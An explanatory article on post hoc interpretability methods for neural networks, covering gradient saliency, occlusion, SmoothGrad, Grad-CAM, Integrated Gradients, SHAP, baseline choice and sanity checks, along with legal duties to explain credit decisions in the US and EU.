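# Limits of saliency maps, attention visualisation and probing classifiers as explanations of neural networks

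## Why networks trained only to predict are explained afterwards

Saliency maps, attention visualisations and probing classifiers are methods for explaining a neural network, a computer program whose behaviour depends on numbers learned in training rather than rules written by a programmer. A saliency map colours the parts of an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, by their estimated importance to the output. An attention visualisation shows how strongly a language model draws on each word of a text while it processes another. A probing classifier, or probe, is a small second model trained to predict a property, such as whether a word is a noun, from the numbers the network computes internally. All three methods produce post hoc explanations, which are accounts of a network's behaviour made after training by a method that played no part in it. Researchers took them up in the 2010s and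 have argued for most of the time since about how reliable they are.

### What training rewards

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another. For an image, the input is the brightness of each pixel. For a text, each word or fragment of a word (a token) has its own list of numbers. The network works through the input in layers. A typical layer multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable numbers, the weights, adds up the products and applies a simple fixed function, for instance one that replaces negative results with zero. In symbols, layer $l$ computes

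$$h_l = \phi(W_l h_{l-1} + b_l),$$

where $h_{l-1}$ is the output of the layer before, $W_l$ and $b_l$ hold the weights, and $\phi$ is the fixed function. The vector $h_l$ is the network's activation at that layer for that input. The last layer's numbers become probabilities, such as 0.9 for "cat" and 0.1 for "dog".

Training starts from random weights. For each example, the training program computes a loss, which is large when the network gave the right answer a low probability. The usual loss is $-\log p$, where $p$ is that probability. It is about 0.1 when $p$ is 0.9, and 2.3 when $p$ is 0.1. The program then computes the gradient of the loss, which lists how fast the loss changes with each weight. It moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over millions or billions of examples. Language models learn in the same way. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable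 Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) gives their basic loss as the average of $-\log p$ for the next token over every position in the text.

The prediction loss depends only on the network's output. If two networks give identical probabilities on every training example, their losses are identical, even if one uses steps a person could follow and the other relies on accidental correlations. Nothing in the training therefore favours the network that is easier to follow. The later stages of training a chatbot, in which people or programs rate its answers, also mostly score the answer, not how the network arrived at it.

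### How the three methods arose

Researchers were studying the insides of neural networks before today's large ones existed. In 1991 Jeffrey Elman used a standard statistical technique to trace how the internal state of a small network changed as it read a sentence word by word. The need to explain networks became more pressing in 2012, when AlexNet, an image classifier with about 60 million weights, won the ImageNet recognition contest by a wide margin. Much larger networks followed, first for images and then for language, and nobody had specified how any of them should do their work. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write, "We specify how models learn, but not what they learn." They cite AlexNet as an example. Two years after the contest, Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus visualised what its layers responded to and found that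 the early layers detected edges and the deeper ones increasingly complex patterns, although nobody had specified that the network should detect edges.

Saliency maps date from 2013, when Karen Simonyan and colleagues took the gradient of a class's score with respect to the pixels, instead of the weights, and displayed it as an image. Probes became common between 2016 and 2019, when researchers trained small classifiers to see whether they could recover syntactic categories, semantic roles or sentence length from a layer's activations. Attention visualisations followed the transformer, the 2017 design behind most current language models, because it computes explicit attention weights between positions in a text, which researchers could draw directly.

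### Reasons for explaining finished networks

The alternative is to build a network whose workings people can follow from the start. Developers have mostly not done so, in large part because they expected such a network to be less accurate. Madsen and colleagues at the company Guide Labs say this belief led developers to train the most capable model possible and then try to reverse-engineer it. They reject the belief, as the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin did before them, and report that the constraints they built into training reduced performance by a small amount that did not grow with scale. Guide Labs builds such models, so it has an interest in this result, but the belief influenced what developers built whether or not it is true.

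An organisation may have to explain a network after training because it cannot train a new one. A hospital that buys a diagnostic network, or a bank whose credit model was built by a team that has since left, has the finished weights but may have neither the data nor the money to retrain. Post hoc methods suit this situation because they leave the network unchanged. A basic saliency map takes one gradient computation per image, and a probe needs some labelled examples and a little training of its own. However, most of these methods require access to the network's internals, such as gradients or activations, which a customer who uses a model only through a website does not have.

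Researchers also study networks trained only to predict because they are curious about what prediction alone produces. When Andrej Karpathy and others examined networks trained on text in 2015 and 2016, they found individual units that tracked quotation marks, brackets, line length or negation. Barez and colleagues take this as evidence that interpretable structure can emerge without supervision. Researchers could not have obtained that evidence from a network with such structure built in.

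### Legal demands for reasons

Some people also have a legal right to reasons. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a lender that refuses an application, or worsens the terms of an existing account, to give the applicant specific reasons in an adverse action notice. Regulation B, which implements the act, and the official interpretation from the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) set out the details. According to the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, as it stood in August 2026, the reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender must disclose every factor that was a principal reason, but it can simply list a factor such as "length of residence" without explaining how or why it counted against the applicant.

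The CFPB prescribes no single method for picking the reasons, but its example methods fit a traditional scorecard, in which each factor earns the applicant points and the total decides. The lender compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average for, say, applicants who only just passed, and names the factors with the largest shortfall. A neural network has no such points, because its layers mix the factors together, so the lender needs another way to get a number for each factor. Attribution scores, which a post hoc method gives to the parts of an input for their importance to the output, seem well suited to this. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) reports that several authors have proposed using explanation methods to write the notices, and examines a US bank's proposal to choose its reasons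 by attribution score.

In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the CFPB stated that the duty to give reasons applies whatever technology a lender uses, and that a lender cannot use its failure to understand its own model as a defence. In a footnote, the bureau added that post hoc explanations only approximate a model and that lenders must still be able to validate the approximation, "which may not be possible with less interpretable models".

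The bureau withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents, in a notice in the Federal Register (2025). It said that it wanted to issue guidance only where this is necessary and reduces the burden of compliance, and that it was cutting its enforcement back to what statutes require. Morgan Lewis' *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining*, a law firm's list, still listed the circular as withdrawn in April 2026. But the circular only interpreted a duty set out in the act and in Regulation B, which both remain in force. Regulation B changed on 21 July 2026. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists changes concerning policies that disadvantage a group without mentioning it, the discouragement of applicants, and credit programmes for particular groups, but none concerning adverse action notices. A US lender therefore still owes a rejected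 applicant accurate reasons, whatever kind of model it uses.

In the European Union, the right to an explanation comes from data protection law. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people subject to certain automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to deal with someone, according to the law firm Arthur Cox. A later case concerned an Austrian mobile phone operator that had refused a customer because of an automated credit assessment. The CJEU ruled that the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision, according to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). This means explaining the procedure and principles without handing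 over the algorithm. If trade secrets prevent disclosure, closed proceedings are possible, according to Data Protection Hub's summary, *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

The right under the GDPR already applies, and the EU's AI Act will add duties for the makers and users of systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness, as Leaseurope, the leasing industry's federation, points out. The duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, has delayed them until 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

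### Faithfulness and plausibility

An applicant can understand a false reason for a decision perfectly well, but it will be of little help in challenging that decision. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) argues that plausibility, "how convincing the interpretation is to humans", should be kept separate from faithfulness, "how accurately it reflects the true reasoning process of the model". A network has no reasoning process in the everyday sense, so in practice faithfulness concerns what the output depends on and how the network computes it.

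Suppose a network rejects a loan application because the applicant's car is old. It would have approved the loan if the car were newer, but smaller debts would not have changed the decision. A notice citing the applicant's debts would be plausible but unfaithful. US law requires the lender to give the faithful reason, the car's age, although it would baffle most applicants. The CFPB uses "age of automobile" as an example of a reason that a lender must disclose even if the applicant may not see how it relates to creditworthiness.

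Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. Their example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and assumes the explanation gives the model's actual grounds. Shanklin and colleagues add a clinician who wants to know whether a diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence, and a developer looking for the source of an error. An unfaithful explanation could lead the clinician to rely on the network for the wrong reasons and the developer to correct the wrong thing, and both are less likely to question it if it is plausible.

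Asking people whether an explanation looks right cannot establish that it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that if people knew how the network worked, they would not need the explanation. Showing that explanations help people make better decisions is not enough either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words in a text when the network's answer is correct, and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would come to trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights and would perform better, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the network reached its answers.

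They also argue that faithfulness is a matter of degree. An explanation is an approximation and loses information, so a critic can expect to find inputs for which it departs from what the network does. They call strictly faithful interpretation a "unicorn" and ask instead how faithful a method is for particular tasks and inputs. It might be faithful enough for judging the sentiment of film reviews but not for answering questions, or for some groups of similar inputs but not others. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adopts both their definitions and the idea of degrees. Measuring those degrees is harder, and Shanklin and colleagues show that existing measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

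### Presence and use

Explanations that draw on a network's activations face a further difficulty, because information can be present in a network without having any effect on its output. Take a toy credit network whose middle layer holds two numbers, the applicant's income $h_1$ and a code for the applicant's postcode $h_2$, and whose output is

$$\text{score} = 2h_1 + 0 \cdot h_2.$$

A probe trained on the middle layer could predict the postcode without error, so the postcode is decodable, but no change to $h_2$ can alter the score. Replacing the 0 with 0.5 leaves the layer's activations and the probe's accuracy unchanged, but applicants' postcodes now affect whether they get a loan. An intervention that changes $h_2$ while holding $h_1$ fixed distinguishes the two cases, because the score changes only in the second.

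Real networks have thousands of unlabelled activations per layer, so the difference between the information they hold and the information they use is much harder to see. There is also no reason to expect them to hold only what they use, because the loss penalises wrong outputs, not information that leaves the output unchanged. Madsen and colleagues note that a probe shows that information can be decoded, but not whether the model uses it. Barez and colleagues write that the probing studies of 2016 to 2019 left "a rich catalogue of information that was present in model activations", and they advise care in drawing conclusions from it.

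## How saliency maps are computed

To make a saliency map, a researcher needs a trained network, one input and one output to explain. For an image classifier, the output is usually a class score, the number that the last layer computes for a class such as "cat" before the network turns the scores into probabilities. Researchers mostly prefer the class score to the probability because the probability of "cat" also rises when the score for "dog" falls. A saliency method then computes an attribution score for every pixel or region. Most methods also work on the words of a text or the columns of a table.

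### The gradient

Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients during training, can also compute how fast a class score changes with each pixel. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started from the case of a linear model, where the score is a weighted sum of the pixels and the size of each weight shows how much its pixel matters. A deep network is not linear, but close to a particular image $x_0$ a linear function approximates it:

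$$S_c(x) \approx w^\top x + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x}\right|_{x_0}.$$

Here $S_c$ is the score of class $c$, and $w$ is its gradient at the image. The gradient has three numbers per pixel, one each for red, green and blue. Simonyan and colleagues ignored the signs, kept the largest of the three and displayed it as brightness. The brightest pixels are those where a tiny change would affect the score most.

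They expected these pixels to lie on the object, and to a fair extent they do. In the 2013 ImageNet localisation contest, they used the maps to draw boxes around objects and had an error rate of 46.4% with five guesses per image. The winning entry had an error rate of 29.9%, but it had been trained on the objects' locations, whereas their network had learned only from labels such as "cat".

How a map looks also depends on how the software displays the gradients. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) point out in *SmoothGrad* that a few pixels often have far larger gradients than the rest, so the map is almost entirely black unless the software caps the extreme values. They got clearer pictures on ImageNet by ignoring the gradients' signs, perhaps because the gradient for an object such as a ball is negative when the ball is darker than its background and positive when it is lighter.

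### Covering part of the image

A more direct method, called occlusion, is to hide part of the image and run the network again. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. The resulting map shows how far the probability falls when the square covers each region.

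One photograph shows a Pomeranian with a ball. When a square covered the dog's face, the probability of "Pomeranian" dropped sharply, and the network's top answer became "tennis ball". In a photograph of a car, the most strongly activated pattern detector in a late layer responded to the lettering on the car, but covering a wheel worsened the classification more than covering the lettering did.

Occlusion is an intervention, so a fall in the probability is a real effect of covering that part of the image. The missing face may not be the cause, though, because the network may be reacting to the grey square, which makes the picture an out-of-distribution input. Occlusion can also miss evidence that appears twice in the image. If either of a dog's eyes is enough for the network, covering one of them changes nothing, so both get a low score. Occlusion is also slower than computing the gradient,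 because it runs the network once for every position of the square, while the gradient needs a single backward pass.

### Small changes and large ones

In a model that scores loan applications, the gradient for debt gives the effect of a tiny reduction in debt, expressed as a rate per pound. A rejected applicant might instead ask whether the bank would have approved the loan if they had no debts. In a linear model, the effect of removing the whole debt can be calculated from the gradient, because removing £5,000 has 5,000 times the effect of removing £1. In a neural network, the effect of a tiny change may be no guide to the effect of a large one.

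Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a very small example. It uses the ReLU, the function that replaces negative numbers with zero, and has a single input:

$$f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x).$$

The output of $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$ rises linearly from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$. For larger $x$, $1 - x$ is negative, so the ReLU gives zero and the output stays at 1. The gradient at $x = 2$ is therefore 0, and a gradient map would mark the input as irrelevant, although it is the only input and it raised the output from 0 to 1. The gradient correctly shows that a small change, such as moving $x$ from 2 to 2.01, has no effect, but setting $x$ to 0 would lower the output by 1.

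This flattening is called saturation, and it also happens in large networks. In *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020) faded photographs in from black and recorded the output of Inception V4, an image classifier. The score for the correct class rose while the picture was still faint and then barely changed, so it was nearly flat at the full photograph, where a gradient map is computed.

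### Multiplying, filtering and averaging the gradient

Several methods process the gradient further. The simplest, gradient times input, multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value. *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) explains the product as an estimate of how much the output would change if the pixel were set to zero. The estimate is exact for a linear model, but it assumes that the slope stays constant between the pixel's value and zero. In the saturation example it gives $2 \times 0 = 0$, although the true change is 1.

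Shrikumar and colleagues also trained a network to recognise DNA sequences containing two patterns, GATA and CAGATG. Gradient times input missed GATA, but their method, DeepLIFT, found both patterns. DeepLIFT compares each activation with its value for a reference input.

With images, multiplying by the input copies some of the picture into the map. Smilkov and colleagues note that a black and white edge in a photograph can produce an edge in the map even if the gradient has none there. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, found that the multiplication contributes to maps looking much the same even after the network's weights are replaced with random numbers, so they recommend comparing maps with and without it.

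Guided backpropagation filters the gradient on its way back through the network. Ordinary backpropagation passes the gradient through a ReLU only if the ReLU's input was positive when the network processed the image. In *Striving for Simplicity* (2014), Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues added the condition that the gradient arriving from the layer above must also be positive. This discards the influence of neurons that lower the score, and it produces sharp pictures with recognisable outlines.

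As Springenberg and colleagues acknowledge, the result is not a true gradient. It can even have the wrong sign. Suppose a network has two ReLUs with the same input $x = 1$, and computes

$$2\,\text{ReLU}(x) - 3\,\text{ReLU}(x).$$

The gradient is $2 - 3 = -1$, so raising $x$ lowers the output. Guided backpropagation keeps the $2$ and blocks the $-3$, giving $x$ a score of $+2$. This score shows only the influence that reaches the output along positive routes, not the effect of changing the input. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) found that the guided backpropagation maps for "cat" and "dog" looked very similar for a photograph containing both animals.

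SmoothGrad deals with another defect of gradient maps, their speckle. Smilkov and colleagues added noise to an image that was too faint for a person to notice. The network still classified the image correctly, but the gradient at a single pixel changed considerably. They concluded that an average over nearby images would be more meaningful than the gradient at any one of them. SmoothGrad makes $n$ copies of the image, adds different random noise to each and averages the gradient maps:

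$$\hat{M}_c(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x}(x + \varepsilon_k), \qquad \varepsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2).$$

The map shows how sensitive the score is, on average, to tiny changes in images like this one. Smilkov and colleagues found that noise of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values worked well, and that using more than 50 copies brought little visible improvement. They chose these settings by looking at the maps, and judged the maps mainly by whether the highlights fell on the object. They also acknowledged that the speckle might accurately reflect what the network does, in which case smoothing makes the map more plausible but less faithful.

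Averaging gradients over a small neighbourhood does not fix saturation. In the one-input example, noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 would move $x$ from 2 to below 1 about once in 3.5 million draws, so the average gradient would still be almost exactly zero.

### Grad-CAM

Selvaraju and colleagues designed Grad-CAM for convolutional networks, which slide small pattern detectors across an image. Each detector produces a feature map, a grid of activations showing where its pattern occurs. Grad-CAM usually takes the feature maps from the last convolutional layer, where the patterns are complex but the maps still show their positions.

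The method first gives each feature map $A^k$ a weight for the class $c$. This is the gradient of the class score $y^c$ with respect to the map's cells, averaged over all $Z$ of them:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}.$$

It then adds up the feature maps using these weights, and sets negative totals to zero:

$$L^c = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big).$$

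Suppose one detector responds to pointed ears and has a weight of 2 for "cat", while another responds to snouts and has a weight of $-1$. A cell with an ear activation of 3 and no snout scores 6. A cell with a snout activation of 4 and no ear totals $-4$, which is set to 0. Selvaraju and colleagues removed the negative values because these probably belong to other classes. They found that without this step the maps sometimes highlighted more than the target class.

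A Grad-CAM map shows where the image contains patterns that raise the class score. The map is coarse, with only 14 by 14 cells in the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues mainly used, and the software stretches it to the size of the photograph. It can locate a cat but can't show whether the stripes or the whiskers mattered. To add detail, Selvaraju and colleagues multiplied the Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map, but the combined map also has the problems of guided backpropagation.

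Some evidence supports Grad-CAM. Its maps for "cat" and "dog" highlight different animals, and they look much like occlusion maps but take far less computation. When Selvaraju and colleagues used them to locate objects, the one-guess error rate was 56.5%, compared with 61.1% for gradient maps of the same network. However, the weights $\alpha_k^c$ are still gradients at the image itself, so they can be close to zero if the later layers have saturated.

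### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues dealt with saturation by measuring the gradient at many points instead of one. Their method, Integrated Gradients, starts from a baseline input $x'$ that stands for the absence of information, such as a black image. It moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real input $x$, computes the gradient at each step, averages these gradients and multiplies the average by the total change in each pixel:

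$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

$F$ is the network's output, and $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input. For a photograph, increasing $\alpha$ gradually brightens the image from black.

In the saturation example, take 0 as the baseline and 2 as the input. The points on the line are $2\alpha$. The gradient is 1 as long as $2\alpha$ is below 1, which covers the first half of the line, and 0 for the rest. The average is 0.5, and

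$$\text{IG} = (2 - 0) \times 0.5 = 1.$$

Integrated Gradients measures how much each pixel contributed to the difference between the output for the baseline and the output for the real image, if all the pixels change together at a steady rate. For example, if a network has only one input and changing it raises the output from 0 to 1, the method attributes the whole increase to that input. In practice, programs approximate the integral with a sum. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were usually enough, though they used up to 1,000 for a translation system.

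### Completeness

It is no accident that the score in the example equals the change in the output. Integrated Gradients satisfies a condition called completeness:

$$\sum_i \text{IG}_i(x) = F(x) - F(x').$$

At each small step along the line from the baseline to the image, each pixel contributes its gradient times its change in value to the change in output. Adding up a pixel's contributions gives its score, so the scores sum to the total change in output. If the output for the baseline is close to zero, the scores sum to nearly the entire output for the image.

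Completeness appealed to users who wanted a model's output fully accounted for. Sundararajan and colleagues mention a model that sets insurance premiums from people's credit data, where every part of the premium should be traceable to something. For a network that predicted whether a molecule would act on a particular target, they reported that pairs of bonded atoms contributed 46% of one molecule's prediction score and all other pairs contributed $-3\%$. A gradient map does not support such statements, because its values do not add up to any particular quantity. Completeness also provides a check on the computation, which needs more steps if the scores do not add up to the change in the output.

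Sundararajan and colleagues had another reason for relying on such conditions, which they call axioms. They could not find an experiment that separated the faults of an attribution method from those of the network or the altered images it used, so they tried to choose a method by its mathematical properties. With the method they chose, they found that a network for classifying questions had learned to treat the name "Charles" as a sign of a yes/no question. In a chemistry network, the method gave identical scores to atoms with different neighbours, which led them to a flaw in the network's design.

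But completeness fixes only the total, so a method that gave the whole change to the top left pixel would satisfy it. Other axioms rule out such methods, and Sundararajan and colleagues argued that a set of them singles out Integrated Gradients among methods that follow a path from baseline to input. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that other researchers found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, then proves that several other sets of axioms do single it out. Being the only method that satisfies a set of axioms does not make a method informative about everything a user wants to know. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that complete methods of this type can do no better than random guessing at some common tasks.

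### Shapley values and SHAP

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published a rule for dividing the proceeds of a joint project among its participants. Applied to a network, the participants are the input's features, such as the columns of a loan application, and the proceeds are the output. Let $N$ be the set of all $d$ features and $v(S)$ the output when only the features in the set $S$ are known. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is

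$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d - |S| - 1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

The bracket is the change in the output when feature $i$ is added to the features in $S$. The fraction in front is the probability that exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$ when features are added in random order (Sarpong and Commey, 2026, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*). A feature's Shapley value is therefore the average change in the output when it is added, taken over all orderings.

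Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, based the SHAP method on this rule. They proved that, once $v$ is fixed, Shapley values are the only scores of their type with three properties. The scores add up to the output, counting a fixed starting value. A missing feature scores zero. If a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination, its score does not fall. Exact computation for $d$ features needs up to $2^d$ combinations, about a million for 20 features, so they proposed Kernel SHAP, which tests a sample of combinations and fits a weighted linear model to the results.

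Shapley values and Integrated Gradients can disagree even when both are complete and use the same baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with a baseline of $(0, 0)$ and an input of $(1, 3)$, where the output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated Gradients attributes the whole increase to $x_1$, because $x_1$ is the smaller input all along the straight line between the two points. The Shapley value changes the inputs from their baseline values one at a time and averages over both orders. In either order, the first change leaves the output at 0 and the second raises it to 1, so each input gets one half. They concede that preferring either answer seems "somewhat subjective".

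SHAP also has to define a network's output when some features are unknown, since most networks need a value for every input. Lundberg and Lee define it as the average output over cases that share the known features. Because this is hard to estimate, their practical methods often fill in the unknown features as if they were unrelated to the known ones. This choice can decide whether a feature gets any credit. Suppose a network gives applicants with high incomes a score of 1 and everyone else 0, and ignores their postcodes. Half the applicants have high incomes, and they all live in one postcode where nobody else lives. A high earner's score is 0.5 above the average. Lundberg and Lee's definition splits this 0.5 equally between income and postcode, because knowing either one is enough to determine the score. Treating the two features as unrelated gives all the credit to income.

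If the unknown features are filled in independently, learning the postcode never changes the expected score, so income gets the whole 0.5 and the postcode gets 0. Under the original definition, if the postcode is learned first, it reveals the income and raises the expected score to 1. Income and postcode then get 0.25 each, even though changing the postcode could not affect the network's output.

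### The choice of baseline input

Integrated Gradients also needs a baseline. If the baseline is a black image, black pixels in the photograph always score zero, even if the network relies on them. This is because the formula multiplies each average gradient by $x_i - x'_i$, the difference between the pixel's values in the photograph and the baseline. Sturmfels and colleagues found that with a black baseline, the map for a photograph of a killer whale did not highlight the black parts of the whale.

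A toy detector for black balls on white backgrounds shows how far this can go. Let $x_1$ be the brightness of the ball and $x_2$ the brightness of the background, with 0 for black and 1 for white, and let the output be

$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_2(1 - x_1).$$

The output for a black ball on white, $(0, 1)$, is 1. Three baselines give three different explanations of it:

| Baseline | Output for the baseline | Score of the ball | Score of the background |
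|---|---|---|---|
| Black (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| White (1, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Grey (0.5, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.375 |

Each row satisfies completeness for the same network and photograph. The photograph differs from the black baseline only in the background, so the background gets all the credit. It differs from the white baseline only in the ball, so there the ball gets all the credit. Sarpong and Commey discuss a similar example and conclude that such attributions are all valid, because each compares the input with a different baseline.

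In tabular data, zero can be a meaningful value. Sturmfels and colleagues imagine a model that has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. If the baseline is zero and a patient's blood sugar is also zero, the method attributes none of the model's prediction to blood sugar, even though that level would be fatal.

Sturmfels and colleagues consider several alternative baselines for images, each with its own drawback, and reach no conclusion about which is best. A blurred copy of the photograph gives higher scores to pixels that differ from their neighbours. An image of random noise will match the photograph at some pixels by chance, and those pixels score close to zero. The image that differs most from the photograph avoids such matches but contains a lot of information about the photograph, so it hardly represents an absence of information. Averaging the results over many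 baselines drawn from the training data avoids favouring one colour but takes more computation.

The choice of baseline can change the main reason a lender gives for rejecting an applicant. Suppose a model computes income minus twice the debts, both in thousands of pounds, and rejects someone with an income of 30 and debts of 10. Compared with an average applicant who only just passed, with an income of 35 and debts of 8, the rejected applicant loses 5 points on income and 4 on debts, so the main reason is income. Compared with the average of all successful applicants, with an income of 40 and debts of 4, they lose 10 points on income and 12 on debts, so the main reason is debts.

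## Do saliency maps depend on what the network has learned?

Every saliency method runs a network to make its maps, but the maps may not reflect what the network learned in training. A map that traces the outline of a bird may look convincing, yet a program could draw the same outline from the photograph alone. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests that compare a trained network's maps with those of a network whose learning the researchers have destroyed or corrupted. If a method produces much the same map for both networks, it cannot help a developer find a fault in the trained one.

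### The two randomisation tests

In the first test, Adebayo and colleagues replaced the trained weights with random numbers, starting with the last layer and working back towards the image. After each step they made a new map and compared it with the original. They also randomised each layer on its own, leaving the others trained. For ImageNet photographs they used the classifier Inception v3, which they randomised in 17 steps. They repeated the test on a small convolutional network and a fully connected one, trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) and small pictures of clothes (Fashion MNIST).

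In the second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the digits and clothes, so that a picture of a 3 might be labelled 8, and trained new networks until these reproduced over 95% of the shuffled labels. A network can only do this by memorising the pictures, and these networks did no better than chance on new pictures. The researchers give the example of CT scans: if a map stays the same when the network is trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, it does not explain how a scan relates to the correct diagnosis.

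They measured the similarity of two maps in four ways. The first two are rank correlations, one calculated with the signs of the attribution scores and one without. A rank correlation compares the order of the pixels when sorted by score, and is 1 for the same order and 0 for no relation. The third measure, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares the maps patch by patch, and the fourth compares the directions of their edges. As a check, they compared real gradient maps with random noise, and the average similarity was close to zero on all four measures.

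| Method | Random weights | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Map changed | Map changed substantially |
| Grad-CAM | Map changed | Map changed and became more disconnected |
| Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients | Signs changed, but the outline of the object remained | Signs changed, but the outline remained |
| Guided backpropagation | Map barely changed (later corrected) | Map changed, but still highlighted most of the digit |

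Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the gradient and Grad-CAM pass the tests, while guided backpropagation fails, both alone and combined with Grad-CAM. But the result for Grad-CAM depends partly on the measure. On Inception v3, its SSIM scores stayed among the highest, close to those of the two methods that failed.

Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients are harder to judge. Their maps for a photograph of a junco, a small bird, still showed its outline after several steps of randomisation. The rank correlation with the original map stayed high when the signs of the values were ignored, but when they were kept it fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. Both results follow from multiplying by the input, which makes a digit stand out from its black background whatever the gradient is. When Adebayo and colleagues multiplied pictures by random numbers instead of gradients,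 the structure of the picture still dominated the result. Anyone judging by eye could mistake the map of a network trained on shuffled labels for a genuine explanation.

### The correction

The original result for guided backpropagation was too strong. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, got different maps when they repeated the test, and confirmed that a bug in the original code had kept the maps identical when the early layers were randomised. Adebayo has published an erratum in the original paper's code repository, withdrawing the claim that guided backpropagation is completely invariant to random weights. Randomising the layers nearest the image does distort the maps, but they still don't depend on the weights of the higher layers. Even with every layer random, the map looks very similar to the input image.

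Adebayo considers the paper's overall findings unchanged. The correction does weaken one of the paper's most striking examples, an X-ray for which the guided maps of a trained network and a completely random network were virtually indistinguishable. But the remaining insensitivity is serious, because the higher layers combine the patterns in an image into scores for particular classes. A map that does not depend on those layers cannot explain why the network classified an image as a cat rather than a dog.

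### Comparison with an edge detector

An edge detector is a standard program that marks sharp changes in an image's brightness, without a neural network or training data. Adebayo and colleagues compared its output with saliency maps of the same photographs and found a striking resemblance, which was closest for guided backpropagation and its variants. People tend to see the highlighted edges as an explanation because a bird's edges lie on the bird, where they expect the evidence for "bird" to be.

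Adebayo and colleagues also showed how a network's design can produce edges without any training. Take a row of six pixels with brightness 3, 3, 3, 1, 1, 1. For each neighbouring pair, let an untrained detector with arbitrary weights compute

$$\text{ReLU}(2 \times \text{right} - \text{left}),$$

and let the network's output be the sum over all five pairs. The detector gives a positive result for every pair except the one in the middle, where $2 \times 1 - 3 = -1$ and the ReLU outputs zero. An active pair contributes 2 to the gradient of its right pixel and $-1$ to that of its left pixel. The gradients of the four inner pixels are therefore 1, 2, $-1$ and 1. Within each uniform stretch the gradient is the same, and it differs only at the two pixels on either side of the edge. So even the plain gradient, which passes both tests, can trace edges in a simple enough network.

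### Why altered backward passes reconstruct the image

Guided backpropagation discards negative values on the way back through each ReLU. In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) proved that this is enough to approximately recover the input image in a small convolutional network with random weights and many detectors.

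A two-pixel example shows why. The patch is $(1, 0)$, and four detectors have weights $(1, 1)$, $(1, -1)$, $(-1, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$. A detector is active if the sum of the pixels, each multiplied by its weight, is positive. Only $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$ are active, and their average is $(1, 0)$, the patch itself. In general, the weight vectors of random detectors that are active for a patch point in all directions within 90 degrees of it, so their average points towards the patch.

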